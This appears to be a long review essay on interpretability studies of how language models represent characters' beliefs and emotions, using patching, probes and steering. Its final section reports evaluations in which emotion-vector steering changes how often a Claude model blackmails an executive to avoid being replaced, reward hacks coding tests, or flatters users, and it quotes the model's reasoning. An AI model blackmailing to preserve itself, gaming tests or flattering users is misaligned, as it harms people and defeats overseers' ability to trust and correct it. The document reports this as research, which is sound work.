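A character in the restaurant stories either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it, so whenever the answer isn't "unknown", a model could get it right by giving the true contents. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used short texts in which belief and fact conflict. In one, Anna believes that a cup is blue, but it is red, and the model has to complete a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the facts. They studied models with 7 and 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 families.

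They found that the model keeps the colour separate from the information about whose colour it is. A *value slot*, a small part of the activation, controls which colour the model names. A *router*, at the end of the sentence to be completed, controls whether the model names the real colour or the one Anna believes the object to be. To show this, they took the router's part of the activation from a text about someone's belief concerning a different object in a different colour, and spliced it into a sentence that the model would normally complete with the real colour. Every time, the model switched to the colour Anna believed the object to be and never named the colour from the other text, so the spliced activation, as with the beer, determined which colour the model looked up rather than supplying one.

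The value slot, by contrast, does not distinguish belief from fact. Steele and colleagues trained a method to find the part of the activation that controls answers about Anna's belief, and that same part controlled answers about the real colour almost as well, at 87% to 95% of its full effect. A probe on a colour word could perfectly classify whether the word came from a clause about belief or a clause about reality, so the distinction can be decoded, but the slot that controls the colour doesn't depend on it. An experimenter who edited this slot and saw the answer about Anna's belief change might wrongly conclude that the slot represents her belief, when it holds a colour that the model can use in answers about either Anna's belief or the world.

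The slot also doesn't depend on how the belief came about. Some texts state what a character believes, while in others the model has to infer it, as when Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red. In models without assistant training, the part of the activation that controlled one type of belief also controlled the other, at 74% to 97% of its full effect. Rewriting the prompt so that Carol saw Ben instead of Anna changed the answer in 99% of cases, but Steele and colleagues didn't locate the inference inside the model.

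Their most useful experiment for the natural-use test removed the router from ordinary runs without patching anything in. In OLMo-2, this cut correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero, and removing the matching router for facts cut correct answers about the facts from 100% to 2%. Removing a random component of the same size made almost no difference. Accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B started lower (60% and 77%) but collapsed in the same way. The models therefore depend on the router in ordinary runs on these sentences, rather than only responding when someone alters it. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), extends the account beyond belief to other contexts that depart from the actual world, such as fiction.

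### Other stories, longer lists

The original stories involved only two people and two drinks. Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with the 70B model on BigToM, where characters can have false beliefs. In one pair of stories, the right answer for the donor was "thrilling plot", the first of its two possibilities, and the right answer for the recipient was "almond milk", the second of its two. Patching the last token in layers 33 to 51 produced "oat milk", the recipient's first possibility. The stories had completely different subjects, which makes it even less plausible that the patch transferred anything except a position.

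The researchers call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories didn't allow them to repeat every experiment. They also found that the pointer occupied different directions in the activations for BigToM than for the restaurant stories, so a method of reading the pointer that works for one set wouldn't work for the other. The algorithm seems to be the same for both sets, but this difference counts against the pointer under Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of uniformity.

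Ordering IDs are also less important in longer texts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question about who loves what. With twenty people in the list, a patched position controlled the answer if it was near the beginning or the end, but position accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. The effect near the ends is further evidence that such patches don't only do damage, since damage wouldn't lead a model to one particular item out of twenty.

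There the models relied more on two other kinds of pointer. One is based on the word in the question, so that "Ann" leads to whatever is stored with Ann. The other leads straight to the answer word, wherever it occurs in the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula whose predictions showed 95% agreement with the models' next-token probabilities, and it still worked when they put unrelated prose between the items. The general idea that models look up stored information therefore still applies to longer texts, but "first character" and "second character" are partly a product of two-character stories.

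The 80 pairs include only cases the model answered correctly, so they show how a model tracks beliefs when it succeeds, but not how often it uses the same method on stories written without that method in mind. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-70B, a close relative of the model that Prakash and colleagues studied most, got every one of a set of adversarially chosen belief stories wrong.

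Richer stories are still difficult for newer models. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 100 episodes involving deception, misperception and delayed news, each written as both a narrative and a conversation. The models answered questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four people were together when they saw the cake being moved, the answer is the same as for "Where does Amy think the cake is?" The paper therefore uses questions in which each added person's perspective depends on a different event. Only 2.5% of the four-person questions in Hi-ToM, an older test, met this standard.

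When they answered directly, the four models averaged 73.5% on questions about one person's belief and 20.0% on questions with four people. Human participants, who weren't allowed to reread the stories, also did badly, scoring 33.3% across all levels. You et al. used causal interventions to trace a recurring type of error to evidence for a shallower belief, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. A system that looks up stored events might make this kind of error, because it can find the right event for a simpler question. The experiments identify which evidence misleads the model, but they don't show that it uses the lookbacks found in the restaurant stories.

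### Answering a question about a belief

The restaurant experiments do well on the content test, within narrow limits. The answer changes according to the content the researchers swapped, across many combinations of characters, containers and drinks. But every outcome is a single answer to one kind of question. In the story of Ana's letter, the test also covered what she does and what she tells a visitor. Nobody has checked whether a patched pointer would similarly affect what a character does and says in text the model writes freely.

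There is also good evidence that the mechanism tracks the characters separately. When Prakash and colleagues swapped only the ordering ID of the character in the question, the model answered as though the question were about the other character, and its answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink. The full agent test would also check whether a patch that changes what Bob believes leaves Carla's belief unchanged, which they didn't do because they asked about only one character per run. This omission matters most for the visibility patches, which replaced the activations for every sentence about who could see whom.

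The prompt itself limits what the experiment can show about natural use. It opens with six rules, the first of which is to track each character's belief. Because these rules precede the story, even the labels the model forms during the story could be a response to that instruction. Steele and colleagues avoided such instructions, and their removal of the router shows that models can depend on a similar mechanism without them. However, they still ask outright what somebody thinks. A novelist seldom does this and instead shows a character's belief through action, for example by having her look for her keys in the wrong drawer.

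Almost no one has run the combination test. Zhu and colleagues came closest. They found a direction using questions about beliefs, then applied it while Mistral predicted what the character would do next. Accuracy in false-belief stories rose from 30% to 40%, compared with 31% for a random direction, so changing the represented belief has a small effect on the predicted action. But the character's desire stayed the same in each story, so the experiment couldn't show whether the belief's effect depends on the desire. Steele and colleagues say that their texts don't test the prediction of action from belief. A model that answers a question about a belief correctly also may not act suitably. The model that Okcu and colleagues placed in a maze sometimes reported a wall correctly and then tried to walk through it.

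The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Suppose Bob has watched Carla fill the cup, so he has a belief about both containers, and the story continues "A customer asked for a beer, so Bob handed her the". Swapping the labels at "beer" and "coffee" should change "bottle" to "cup". If the customer asks for a coffee instead, the same swap should change "cup" to "bottle". A similar experiment could have Bob warn someone about what is in the bottle, and test whether the swap changes the warning. If it did, his belief would affect what he says, as C2 requires, and not only what the model says about him.

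Lookbacks are also not specific to tracking beliefs. The models in *Mixing Mechanisms* use the same kind of positional label to track who loves pie. In Qwen2.5-14B, Sahin and colleagues found a signal that directs attention to either an object's old location or its current one. A character's mistaken belief is only one of the things that can set this signal.

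## Whether belief mechanisms are specific to beliefs

Suppose a food truck is on Elm Avenue when Alice drives past, and the owner later moves it to Juniper Lane. Alice will look for it on Elm Avenue. A photograph taken as she passed also shows it on Elm Avenue. Her belief and the photograph are out of date in the same way, but the photograph can be out of date without anyone believing what it shows. In 1990, the psychologist Deborah Zaitchik used this parallel to test young children. If a child or a language model uses the same method for the photograph as for Alice's belief, that method doesn't depend on Alice having a mind.

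The evidence in people is mixed. Part of the brain above and behind the right ear responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. Many researchers consider this a sign of a mechanism dedicated to reasoning about minds. But *False belief vs. false photographs* (2011) found that the photograph stories put more load on working memory, which could explain the difference. *The neuroscience of theory of mind* (Saxe, 2006) points out that typically developing children do about equally well on false-belief and false-photograph problems, so they may be acquiring a general understanding of representation.

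The photograph also isn't a perfect control. In *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, Perner, Leekam and colleagues tested three- and four-year-olds on both tasks. Average scores were similar, but a child's result on one task barely predicted their result on the other (a correlation of 0.15). Having children look at the back of the photograph while they answered raised their success from about 35% to 67%, but having them look at the person with the false belief hardly helped. The researchers argue that a photograph is outdated but not false, since it correctly shows the past, whereas a belief is about the present and can be wrong. In *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, Perner and Leekam (2008) therefore prefer a false sign as the control, such as a signpost that still points to where the truck used to be. Children's performance on false signs is strongly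 associated with their performance on false beliefs.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Sahin and colleagues ran the photograph control on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated part of the analysis on Gemma-2-27B-it. They wrote belief and photograph versions of three stories, one about the food truck, one about a woman who dyes her hair and one about a library book. In some prompts, the change happens after Alice leaves or after the photographer takes the picture. In others, Alice knows about the change, or the photographer takes the picture after it.

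A third set of prompts contained only code. After `b = a.copy()`, `b` is a separate list, so a later change to `a` doesn't affect it. After `b = a`, `b` is another name (an *alias*) for the same list, so the change also appears in `b`. The copy corresponds to the Alice who drove away, and the alias to the Alice who kept watching.

The researchers patched the output of each of Qwen's 1,920 attention heads, one at a time, at the last token of the prompt. Some pairs of prompts had the same right answer for different reasons. For example, the answer to the destination prompt is Elm Avenue because Alice missed the truck leaving it, and the answer to the source prompt is Elm Avenue because she watched the truck arrive there from Juniper Lane. Patching a head that carried only the answer would change nothing, but patching one that carried whether Alice's belief is out of date should push the model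 towards Juniper Lane, the right answer to neither prompt. In other pairs, the answer changed but the status of the belief stayed the same, or both changed.

The heads that signalled divergence from the world were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46, with little overlap between the two groups. When both the answer and the divergence status changed, the sum of each head's two separate effects had a correlation of 0.98 with its combined effect, compared with 0.81 for the divergence effects alone and 0.72 for the answer effects alone. The result for Gemma was very similar.

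Mostly the same heads signalled divergence in all three tasks. With negative effects set to zero, effects across heads correlated at 0.90 between the belief and code tasks, 0.85 between photograph and code, and 0.76 between belief and photograph. Oddly, the effects in the belief task were more similar to those in the Python code task than to those in the photograph task.

Two tasks can use the same heads but different signals, so Sahin and colleagues also tested whether the signal transfers between tasks. They chose 22 heads that mattered for divergence in the belief stories and steered them with the average difference between outdated and current prompts, computed separately for each task. They measured how much further this moved the answer towards the alternative than a random direction of the same length did. The percentages express each effect as a share of the effect of the tested task's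 own direction.

| Source of the direction | Effect on belief prompts | Effect on photograph prompts | Effect on code prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 20.9 logits (100%) | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 23.2 logits (111%) | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 15.6 logits (75%) | 23% | 100% |

The photograph direction changed the model's answers about Alice slightly more than the belief direction did, even though each task's own direction was tested on the same prompts used to compute it, which should have given it an advantage. Shuffling the directions among the heads reduced the effects to within one logit of the random baseline. Transfer to photographs and code was weaker, and the code direction had less than a quarter of the full effect on photographs. The tasks appear to share part of a signal, with the rest specific to each task. Transfer may also have been weaker partly because the heads were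 chosen for their effects on belief.

The code result goes further than the photograph result because a copied list doesn't represent the original. Perner and colleagues used a similar control with children, stamping the same picture on two dolls' shirts and then changing one shirt. The unchanged shirt isn't a picture of the changed one, and 94% of the children correctly said what was on it, compared with 53% when the question was about a drawing of the doll whose shirt had changed. Representation made the problem harder for these children, but Qwen's divergence heads respond even when there is no representation to be out of date.

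### What the signal carries

In the stories, the outdated answer is always the place mentioned first, so a head that signaled "use the first place" would look just like one that signaled "this belief is out of date". Sahin and colleagues separated these possibilities using code prompts, in which they could change the positions of the relevant items. The divergence heads' outputs differed much more between copies and aliases than with position. Patching these heads also had nearly the same effect when the answer was at the same position in both prompts.

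Another code experiment suggests that "divergence" may not be quite the right word. A copied list can differ from the original in one element and agree in all the others. When the question was about an element that hadn't changed, the heads still distinguished the copy from the alias. After controlling for whether the list was a copy or an alias, the researchers found no clear sign in the heads' outputs of whether the particular element differed. If the same is true of the stories, the signal is closer to "answer from Alice's version" than to "Alice is wrong about this". This would make it more like a representation of belief, since a model has to use Alice's version even when she is right. The evidence is only suggestive, because the heads' outputs correlated even more strongly with the element's position in the text.

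To find out how the signal affects the answer, the researchers added or subtracted the average difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts just before the main retrieval heads. At four times its natural size, this reversed which of the two places those heads attended to more. The answers changed much less:

| Change to the activations | Accuracy on true beliefs, after adding | Accuracy on false beliefs, after subtracting |
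|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 96.9% |
| False-minus-true direction | 64.4% | 94.2% |
| Random direction | 85.8% | 94.7% |
| Direction from shuffled labels | 78.2% | 92.0% |

Subtracting the signal in false-belief stories moved the answer by 13.5 logits on average, but the model still nearly always gave Alice's answer. Restoring the retrieval heads' original queries, which determine where they attend, undid 21% of this shift, compared with 58% in true-belief stories. So the signal affects the answer partly by changing where these heads attend, but other parts of the model also contribute, particularly when Alice is mistaken. Some of those parts could be specific to beliefs, which Sahin and colleagues explicitly don't rule out.

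### Searching for a belief-specific remainder

A mechanism specific to beliefs should respond more strongly to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used this contrast, a method from brain imaging, on 11 language models. They gave each model ten stories of each kind, selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the belief stories relative to the photograph stories, and set those units to zero. This didn't harm performance on false-belief tests significantly more than removing random units did. Removing units selected for hard arithmetic did more harm.

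Ten stories of each kind is a small sample. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used 1,400 items, including controls about things like an old printed bus timetable. Across 20 models, removing the selected units lowered accuracy on tests about mental states more than removing the same number of unselected units did. The difference was small and came mainly from units selected using stories about beliefs and desires or using economic games. In the models where this was checked, removing such units did similar harm to *entity tracking*, the ability to follow where objects are as a text moves them around. The units may well matter for questions about beliefs largely because those questions require entity tracking.

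*Mechanist* (2026), however, reports a few belief-specific heads in Pythia-1B, a small model, including one for beliefs that a text attributes to somebody. The effect of removing these heads grew during training, in step with the model's ability to distinguish beliefs from facts, while removing random heads had little effect. But removing a head that handled every kind of outdated information would also have a larger effect than removing a random head, so this comparison can't distinguish a belief-specific mechanism from Sahin and colleagues' general one.

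Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, conclude that emotional understanding mediates a model's ability to attribute beliefs. They steered Gemma-3-4B with the difference between its activations for right and wrong answers about characters' beliefs, which raised its accuracy on 1,000 false-belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. They then compared its activations with and without steering, using probes for 45 "cognitive actions". Of the 11 layers they examined, the probe for perceiving emotion was active in an average of 1.73 more layers with steering (2.23 in the abstract), and the probe for questioning was active in 1.24 fewer.

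Even with steering, accuracy was only 46.7%, which is below chance because each question had two options. The unsteered model tended to choose what was actually the case, so a vector that only weakened this tendency would have raised the score. Steering corrected 217 answers, but the net gain was 142, so it must also have made about 75 correct answers wrong. The change in the emotion probes is also only a correlation. To show that emotion mediates the improvement, Chulo and Joshi would have to apply the steering vector while holding the emotion-related activations at their original values, and find that the improvement disappeared. They could also test the steering on photograph stories. If steering a model towards the right answer about a photograph also activated the emotion probes, the change would have little to do with understanding people.

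### A switch, or somebody's belief?

One reading of these results is that Qwen records an old location and a current one, as it would for a list in a program, and uses a switch to select between them. On this reading, Qwen has no variable for what Alice believes, and "belief" is only our description of the case in which the switch selects the old location because Alice doesn't know the current one.

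On a more generous reading, a general-purpose component can still play the causal role of a belief, since C2 doesn't require a component used only to represent minds. If the model sets the switch according to what Alice saw, and then uses it to write what Alice does, the switch affects the text in the way her belief should.

Representing a belief requires connecting it to the right mind. Leslie (2000) describes how a child who watches her mother hold a banana to her ear represents four things together: an agent (the mother), an attitude (pretending), a content ("it is a telephone") and the object it is about (the banana). For a false belief, the attitude would be believing. So far, the signal in Qwen has taken only two values, outdated or current. The stories contain one relevant believer and two places, so the model could work out everything else from the question. The more generous interpretation,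 that the signal represents a belief, needs evidence that the model ties the outdated information to the believer in particular.

When there are only two candidate answers, a child can answer correctly without such a connection. The child might reason only that people who didn't see the move will get the answer wrong, and so will look in the wrong one of the two places. *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities* describes a study in which Pesch and colleagues gave 85 four- and five-year-olds versions with three or four options. The children did worse, and when they failed they were more likely to choose an irrelevant option than the real one, as we would expect if some of them knew that the character was mistaken but not what the character believed. Sahin and colleagues also acknowledge that with two candidates, it is hard to distinguish a pointer to a stored answer from a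 general bias in where the retrieval heads attend.

### Binding a belief to its holder

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, offer a precise account of how a model might make such a connection. In their account, an activation stores pairs of *fillers* and *roles*. In "the actor will see the chef", "actor" fills the role of subject and "chef" fills the role of object. The formula for the whole activation h is

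h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where each f is a filler's vector, each r is a role's vector, and W and b translate the result into the model's own coordinates. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid. As a toy example, let "actor" be (1, 2), "chef" be (3, 1), subject be (1, 0) and object be (0, 1). The sum is then a grid with (1, 2) in the subject column and (3, 1) in the object column. If the chef sees the actor, the columns change places. Simply adding the two word vectors would give (4, 3) for both sentences and lose track of who saw whom.

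On this account, activation patching works by changing which filler is bound to a role. If two prompts differ only in their subject, the difference between their activations should be

W((new filler − old filler) ⊗ subject role)

Zhang and McCoy tested this with prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "actor". They used the formula to predict the difference for a new subject, then constructed the patch from that prediction instead of copying an activation from another run. The results matched those of ordinary patching almost perfectly in three language models (correlations above 0.999). The formula accounted for less of the activations as a whole, with R² values only above 0.60 for language models' representations of whole sentences. The constructed patches could still match ordinary ones closely because each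 started from a real activation, so the formula only had to predict what changed.

Their account clarifies the dispute about Qwen, although they didn't test beliefs. To answer where Alice will look, a model has to retrieve the filler of some role. That role could be "the truck's old location", which would fit the switch, or "the truck's location according to Alice", which would fit a belief. In a story with one move and one person who missed it, both roles have the same filler, so Sahin and colleagues' belief stories can't distinguish the two roles.

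A story with three agents could test whether the divergence heads carry only the fact that a belief is outdated or specify whose version of events to consult. Ana leaves a letter in the desk and goes out. Ruth moves it to the piano stool, then goes out too. Tom moves it to the shed and stays at home. Ana will look in the desk, Ruth in the piano stool and Tom in the shed, so Ana and Ruth have outdated beliefs with different contents. An experimenter could then ask the model where Ruth will look, while patching in the divergence heads' outputs from the same story with a question about Ana. The model should still answer "piano stool" if the heads carry only the outdated status, which Ana and Ruth share, but "desk" if they specify whose version to consult. Patching from a question about Tom should produce "shed" in either case, which would confirm that the patch works.

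If the answer stayed at "piano stool", the model might still keep separate beliefs and use other heads to choose between them. So the experimenter should also run the agent test, changing the location stored for Ana and then asking about all three people. If Ruth's answer changes along with Ana's, the sisters share a record of old locations, and the simple switch is the better explanation.

Replacing Ana with a photograph of the letter in the desk, or with a note in the hall that places the letter in the desk, would test whether the model binds information only to people. The note is the closer control because its content, like Ana's belief, is about the present and false. If the model keeps separate records for Ruth, the photograph and the note, it has a general way to store information by source. Such a system could still represent Ruth's belief if her record also combined with her desires,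 as the combination test requires. The note has no desires, so its content should affect where someone goes only if that person reads and believes it.

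## Inferred emotions: reading them and turning them up or down

Researchers were changing the emotional tone of a model's text by adjusting its internal activations years before they tried to swap a character's beliefs. For *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a relative of the LSTM to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. One of its 4,096 units still tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and a classifier that used only this "sentiment neuron" did almost as well as one that used every unit. When they fixed the unit's value while the network generated reviews, the reviews came out positive or negative depending on the value.

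The unit clearly had a causal effect. But a reviewer's feelings and the tone of the review are nearly the same thing, so the unit could have represented either. Distinguishing them requires a wider range of emotions, more than one person who has them, and behaviour that can change while the tone stays the same. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied all three in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large model made by their employer, Anthropic.

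### Building 171 emotion vectors

The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", with 12 stories on each of 100 topics such as a cancelled party or an eviction notice. They told it not to use the emotion word or its close synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what the character did, said and felt physically. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The raw vector for each emotion is its average minus the average over all 171 emotions.

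The raw vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers collected activations from deliberately unemotional dialogues, found the main directions along which these activations varied (enough to account for half the variance), and removed those directions from each vector.

Similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, have similar vectors, while the vectors for joy and sadness point away from each other. The main axis along which the vectors vary correlates with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (its *valence*, r = 0.81), and the second with ratings of how intense it is (its *arousal*, r = 0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find this surprising, since much simpler models of word meaning would probably give similar results.

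The vectors also directly affect which words the model is likely to produce. The "sad" vector raises the logits of "grief", "tears" and "lonely", so it could have made Ines cry on the platform just by promoting sad words.

To check that the vectors respond to more than vocabulary, the researchers wrote prompts that differ only in a number. A user says they have taken some amount of Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. As the dose increased from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell. The researchers took these readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. In another version, the user feels great, has no more pain and wants more pills. Increasing the dose from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg raised the "terrified" reading in the model's later layers but made no clear difference in the early layers.

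Changing a single digit raised the reading, so emotional wording can't explain the rise. But the user in this prompt isn't terrified, and the reading rose even on the user's own words. It seems to track how dangerous the situation is, or how worried the reply will be, rather than the user's state.

### Reading the reply before it exists

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the Assistant's. In one, the user cheerfully announces a plan to drive through the night after 24 hours without sleep. Emotion readings on the full stop ending the user's message correlated only weakly with those at the colon just before the reply (r = 0.11). Readings at the colon predicted those on the first 20 tokens of the reply better (r = 0.87) than readings on the full stop did (r = 0.59). The model has therefore formed much of the reply's emotional pattern before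 it begins writing.

The figure of 0.87 compares two readings of the same vectors, so it doesn't measure how well the readings match the emotion a person would find in the text. Anthropic made a comparison of that kind in its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model answered 450 questions about its own circumstances, and another language model judged how much emotion each answer expressed. The correlations between the readings and these judgements ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence. In one answer, the model described something like resistance and added "Not distress exactly". The judge gave it 1.2 out of 10, but the reading for depression was two standard deviations above average. The vectors may have picked up something the judge missed, or they may have responded to the mention of distress even though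 the model was denying it. In simple sentences such as "I'm not feeling sad", though, the later layers of Sonnet 4.5 did take the "not" into account.

Anthropic also treats the readings as evidence about a model's welfare. In most of its models, questions about the model's own situation raised the sadness reading about as much as messages from distressed users did, but in Mythos Preview the users' messages raised it clearly more. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a commentary on the system card for a later model, warns that a developer who relies on such readings and on self-reports may end up optimising them instead of the welfare they are meant to measure. Optimising the readings would also make them useless as evidence about what causes the text.

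### Whose emotion?

Each story has one main character, but a conversation has at least two speakers, so Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and randomly assigned each speaker an emotion. They built separate vectors for the human's emotion and the assistant's emotion, and did this separately for the human's turns and the assistant's turns.

The vector for "the person now speaking is afraid" was much the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking. The vector for "the other person is afraid" was also much the same in both cases, but it was nearly at right angles to the first. Renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. In Zhang and McCoy's terms, the model seems to bind an emotion to the role of current speaker or other speaker, whoever fills that role. The researchers found no vector reserved for the Assistant,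 though they couldn't rule one out.

They then steered with both kinds of vector while the model replied to "Hi, Claude." When the vector represented the model's own speaker as nervous, the reply expressed hesitation about whether to say anything. When it represented the other speaker as nervous, the reply was "Don't worry, I'm here to help." The reply was reassuring when the other speaker was represented as frightened, and apologetic when that speaker was represented as angry. This is the closest anyone has come to the *agent test* for emotions, because the same emotion affected the reply differently depending on which speaker had it.

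I don't think it quite passes. The vector for the other speaker being angry resembles the present speaker's vectors for "sorry" (cosine 0.36), "guilty" (0.34) and "docile" (0.33). It may therefore produce an apology directly, without the model representing anyone as angry. Some of the replies were also barely coherent. A cleaner test would change one character's emotion in a story with several characters and check that the others behave as before.

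The model can at least keep different people's emotions apart as it processes a text. The researchers wrote 16 texts that gave two people different emotions and then mentioned both again. When a text returned to one person, the measured strength of that person's emotion rose in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. This resembles the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found for beliefs, but nobody has traced the mechanism for emotions.

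Between mentions, the vectors mostly represent whatever emotion matters for the next few words, though earlier context affects them. When a user said their marriage had been "really good" lately, the happiness reading was higher than when they said "really hard", even on the identical sentence that followed, about an anniversary party. But Sofroniew and colleagues found no vector that stayed active for one character in the way that a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading something cheerful.

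The researchers also looked for a representation of a character's lasting mood. They trained a linear probe to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker felt, using dialogues in which the speaker showed the emotion, hid it, talked about something neutral, told a story about a different emotion, or discussed someone else's. The probe was right 39% of the time for neutral topics and between 71% and 83% of the time otherwise, compared with 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, its outputs were very weak, and the passages that scored highest contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. If the model tracks a character's lasting mood, it may do so in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or leave the information at earlier tokens for attention heads to retrieve when needed.

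Vectors from dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion turned out to represent the act of hiding it. In one story, David is afraid because he owes $30,000 to a man who has threatened to kill him. Without steering, David says he is afraid. When the model is steered with the vector for hidden fear, he says, "I'm not afraid of anything." This vector raises the logits of words related to fear, which might explain why "afraid" appears in his answer, but not why he denies being afraid.

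### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities, from helping with creative writing to defrauding elderly people, and scored the activities with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. The "blissful" reading on the words describing an activity correlated with its score (r = 0.71), and the "hostile" reading correlated negatively (r = −0.74). They then steered with each vector on the words for half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised these activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the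 vectors whose readings best predicted the model's preferences also changed them most when used for steering (r = 0.85).

The steering strength makes this result harder to interpret. It was 0.5, meaning the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. When the researchers asked the model to describe an activity at that strength, its description often no longer matched the activity. With "blissful" at 0.3, the model called defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it left out the fraud and wrote about making someone's day brighter. Some of the change in preference may therefore come from the model misreading the option.

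In the same experiment, a probe could read a state at layers where steering had little effect. The probe's readings predicted preferences about equally well at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

The best-known results come from much weaker steering. One test is a version of the blackmail scenario that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave to Opus 4.6. In this version, the model plays Alex, a company's email assistant, and Kyle, the executive in charge of replacing it, is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognises the scenario as a test so often that it doesn't blackmail anyone. In another evaluation, the model has to write code that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution can pass them all. The model can say so or cheat (*reward hacking*), for example by writing code that works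 only on the tests.

| Behaviour | Size of push | No steering | Less "desperate" | More "desperate" | Less "calm" | More "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmailing Kyle | 0.05 | 22% | 0% | 72% | 66% | 0% |
| Cheating on one coding task | 0.05 | 30% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cheating on seven coding tasks | 0.1 | – | about 5% | about 70% | about 65% | about 10% |

The fourteen-fold increase the paper reports, from 5% to 70%, compares the two ends of the steering range rather than the steered model with the unsteered one. The paper also gives the 22% as the blackmail rate in a single scenario, whereas Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives it as the rate across a suite of scenarios.

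In the blackmail scenario, the tone of the text changed along with the behaviour. With "desperate" turned up, Alex's private reasoning grew frantic and ended with "I have to threaten Kyle. It's my only chance to survive." The coding tasks are more informative because the behaviour there could change without the tone changing. One task asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than Python can. With "desperate" turned up, the model detected that the test lists all rose in regular steps and wrote a function that checked ten entries for this pattern, then applied a formula. The function gives wrong answers for any list that breaks the pattern elsewhere. The model's reasoning was composed throughout, with no sign of desperation. With "calm" turned down, the model cheated just as often, but its reasoning included "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and a question about whether it was supposed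 to cheat.

This is the best evidence in the study for the *content test*. The vector made the model do what a desperate programmer might do, in the language of both stories and programmers, instead of leaving desperate words in the text, as it should have if it worked only by promoting them. The vectors also had effects that their pleasantness alone doesn't predict. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, and so did "nervous", since removing nervousness made Alex bolder and less scrupulous. More "loving" made the model more sycophantic, or readier to tell users what they want to hear. By default, the model politely doubted a user's belief that their paintings predicted disasters. With "loving" at 0.1, it called the paintings "a profound gift of presence and love made visible".

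The results for "angry" fit less neatly. It increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, but blackmail became less common beyond that. At 0.1, Alex was so enraged that it told the whole company about the affair, which threw away its leverage over Kyle. Sofroniew and colleagues think that extreme anger disrupted its planning. Angry people do behave like this, so the result could count as a success for the content test. But removing enough "calm" also made Alex email the whole company, so any strong push towards agitation may produce the outburst. Nobody predicted it, and it is easy to find an emotional explanation for a result once it is known.

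### Other models, and a simpler explanation

Sofroniew and colleagues released no code, so van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) rebuilt their method from its description for *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*. They applied it to two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200. At the best layer, the main axis of the emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, close to the 0.81 for Claude. The correlation for arousal was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. It reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but never exceeded 0.21 with Apertus's. They did no steering, so they did not test the finding that the emotion vectors affect behaviour.

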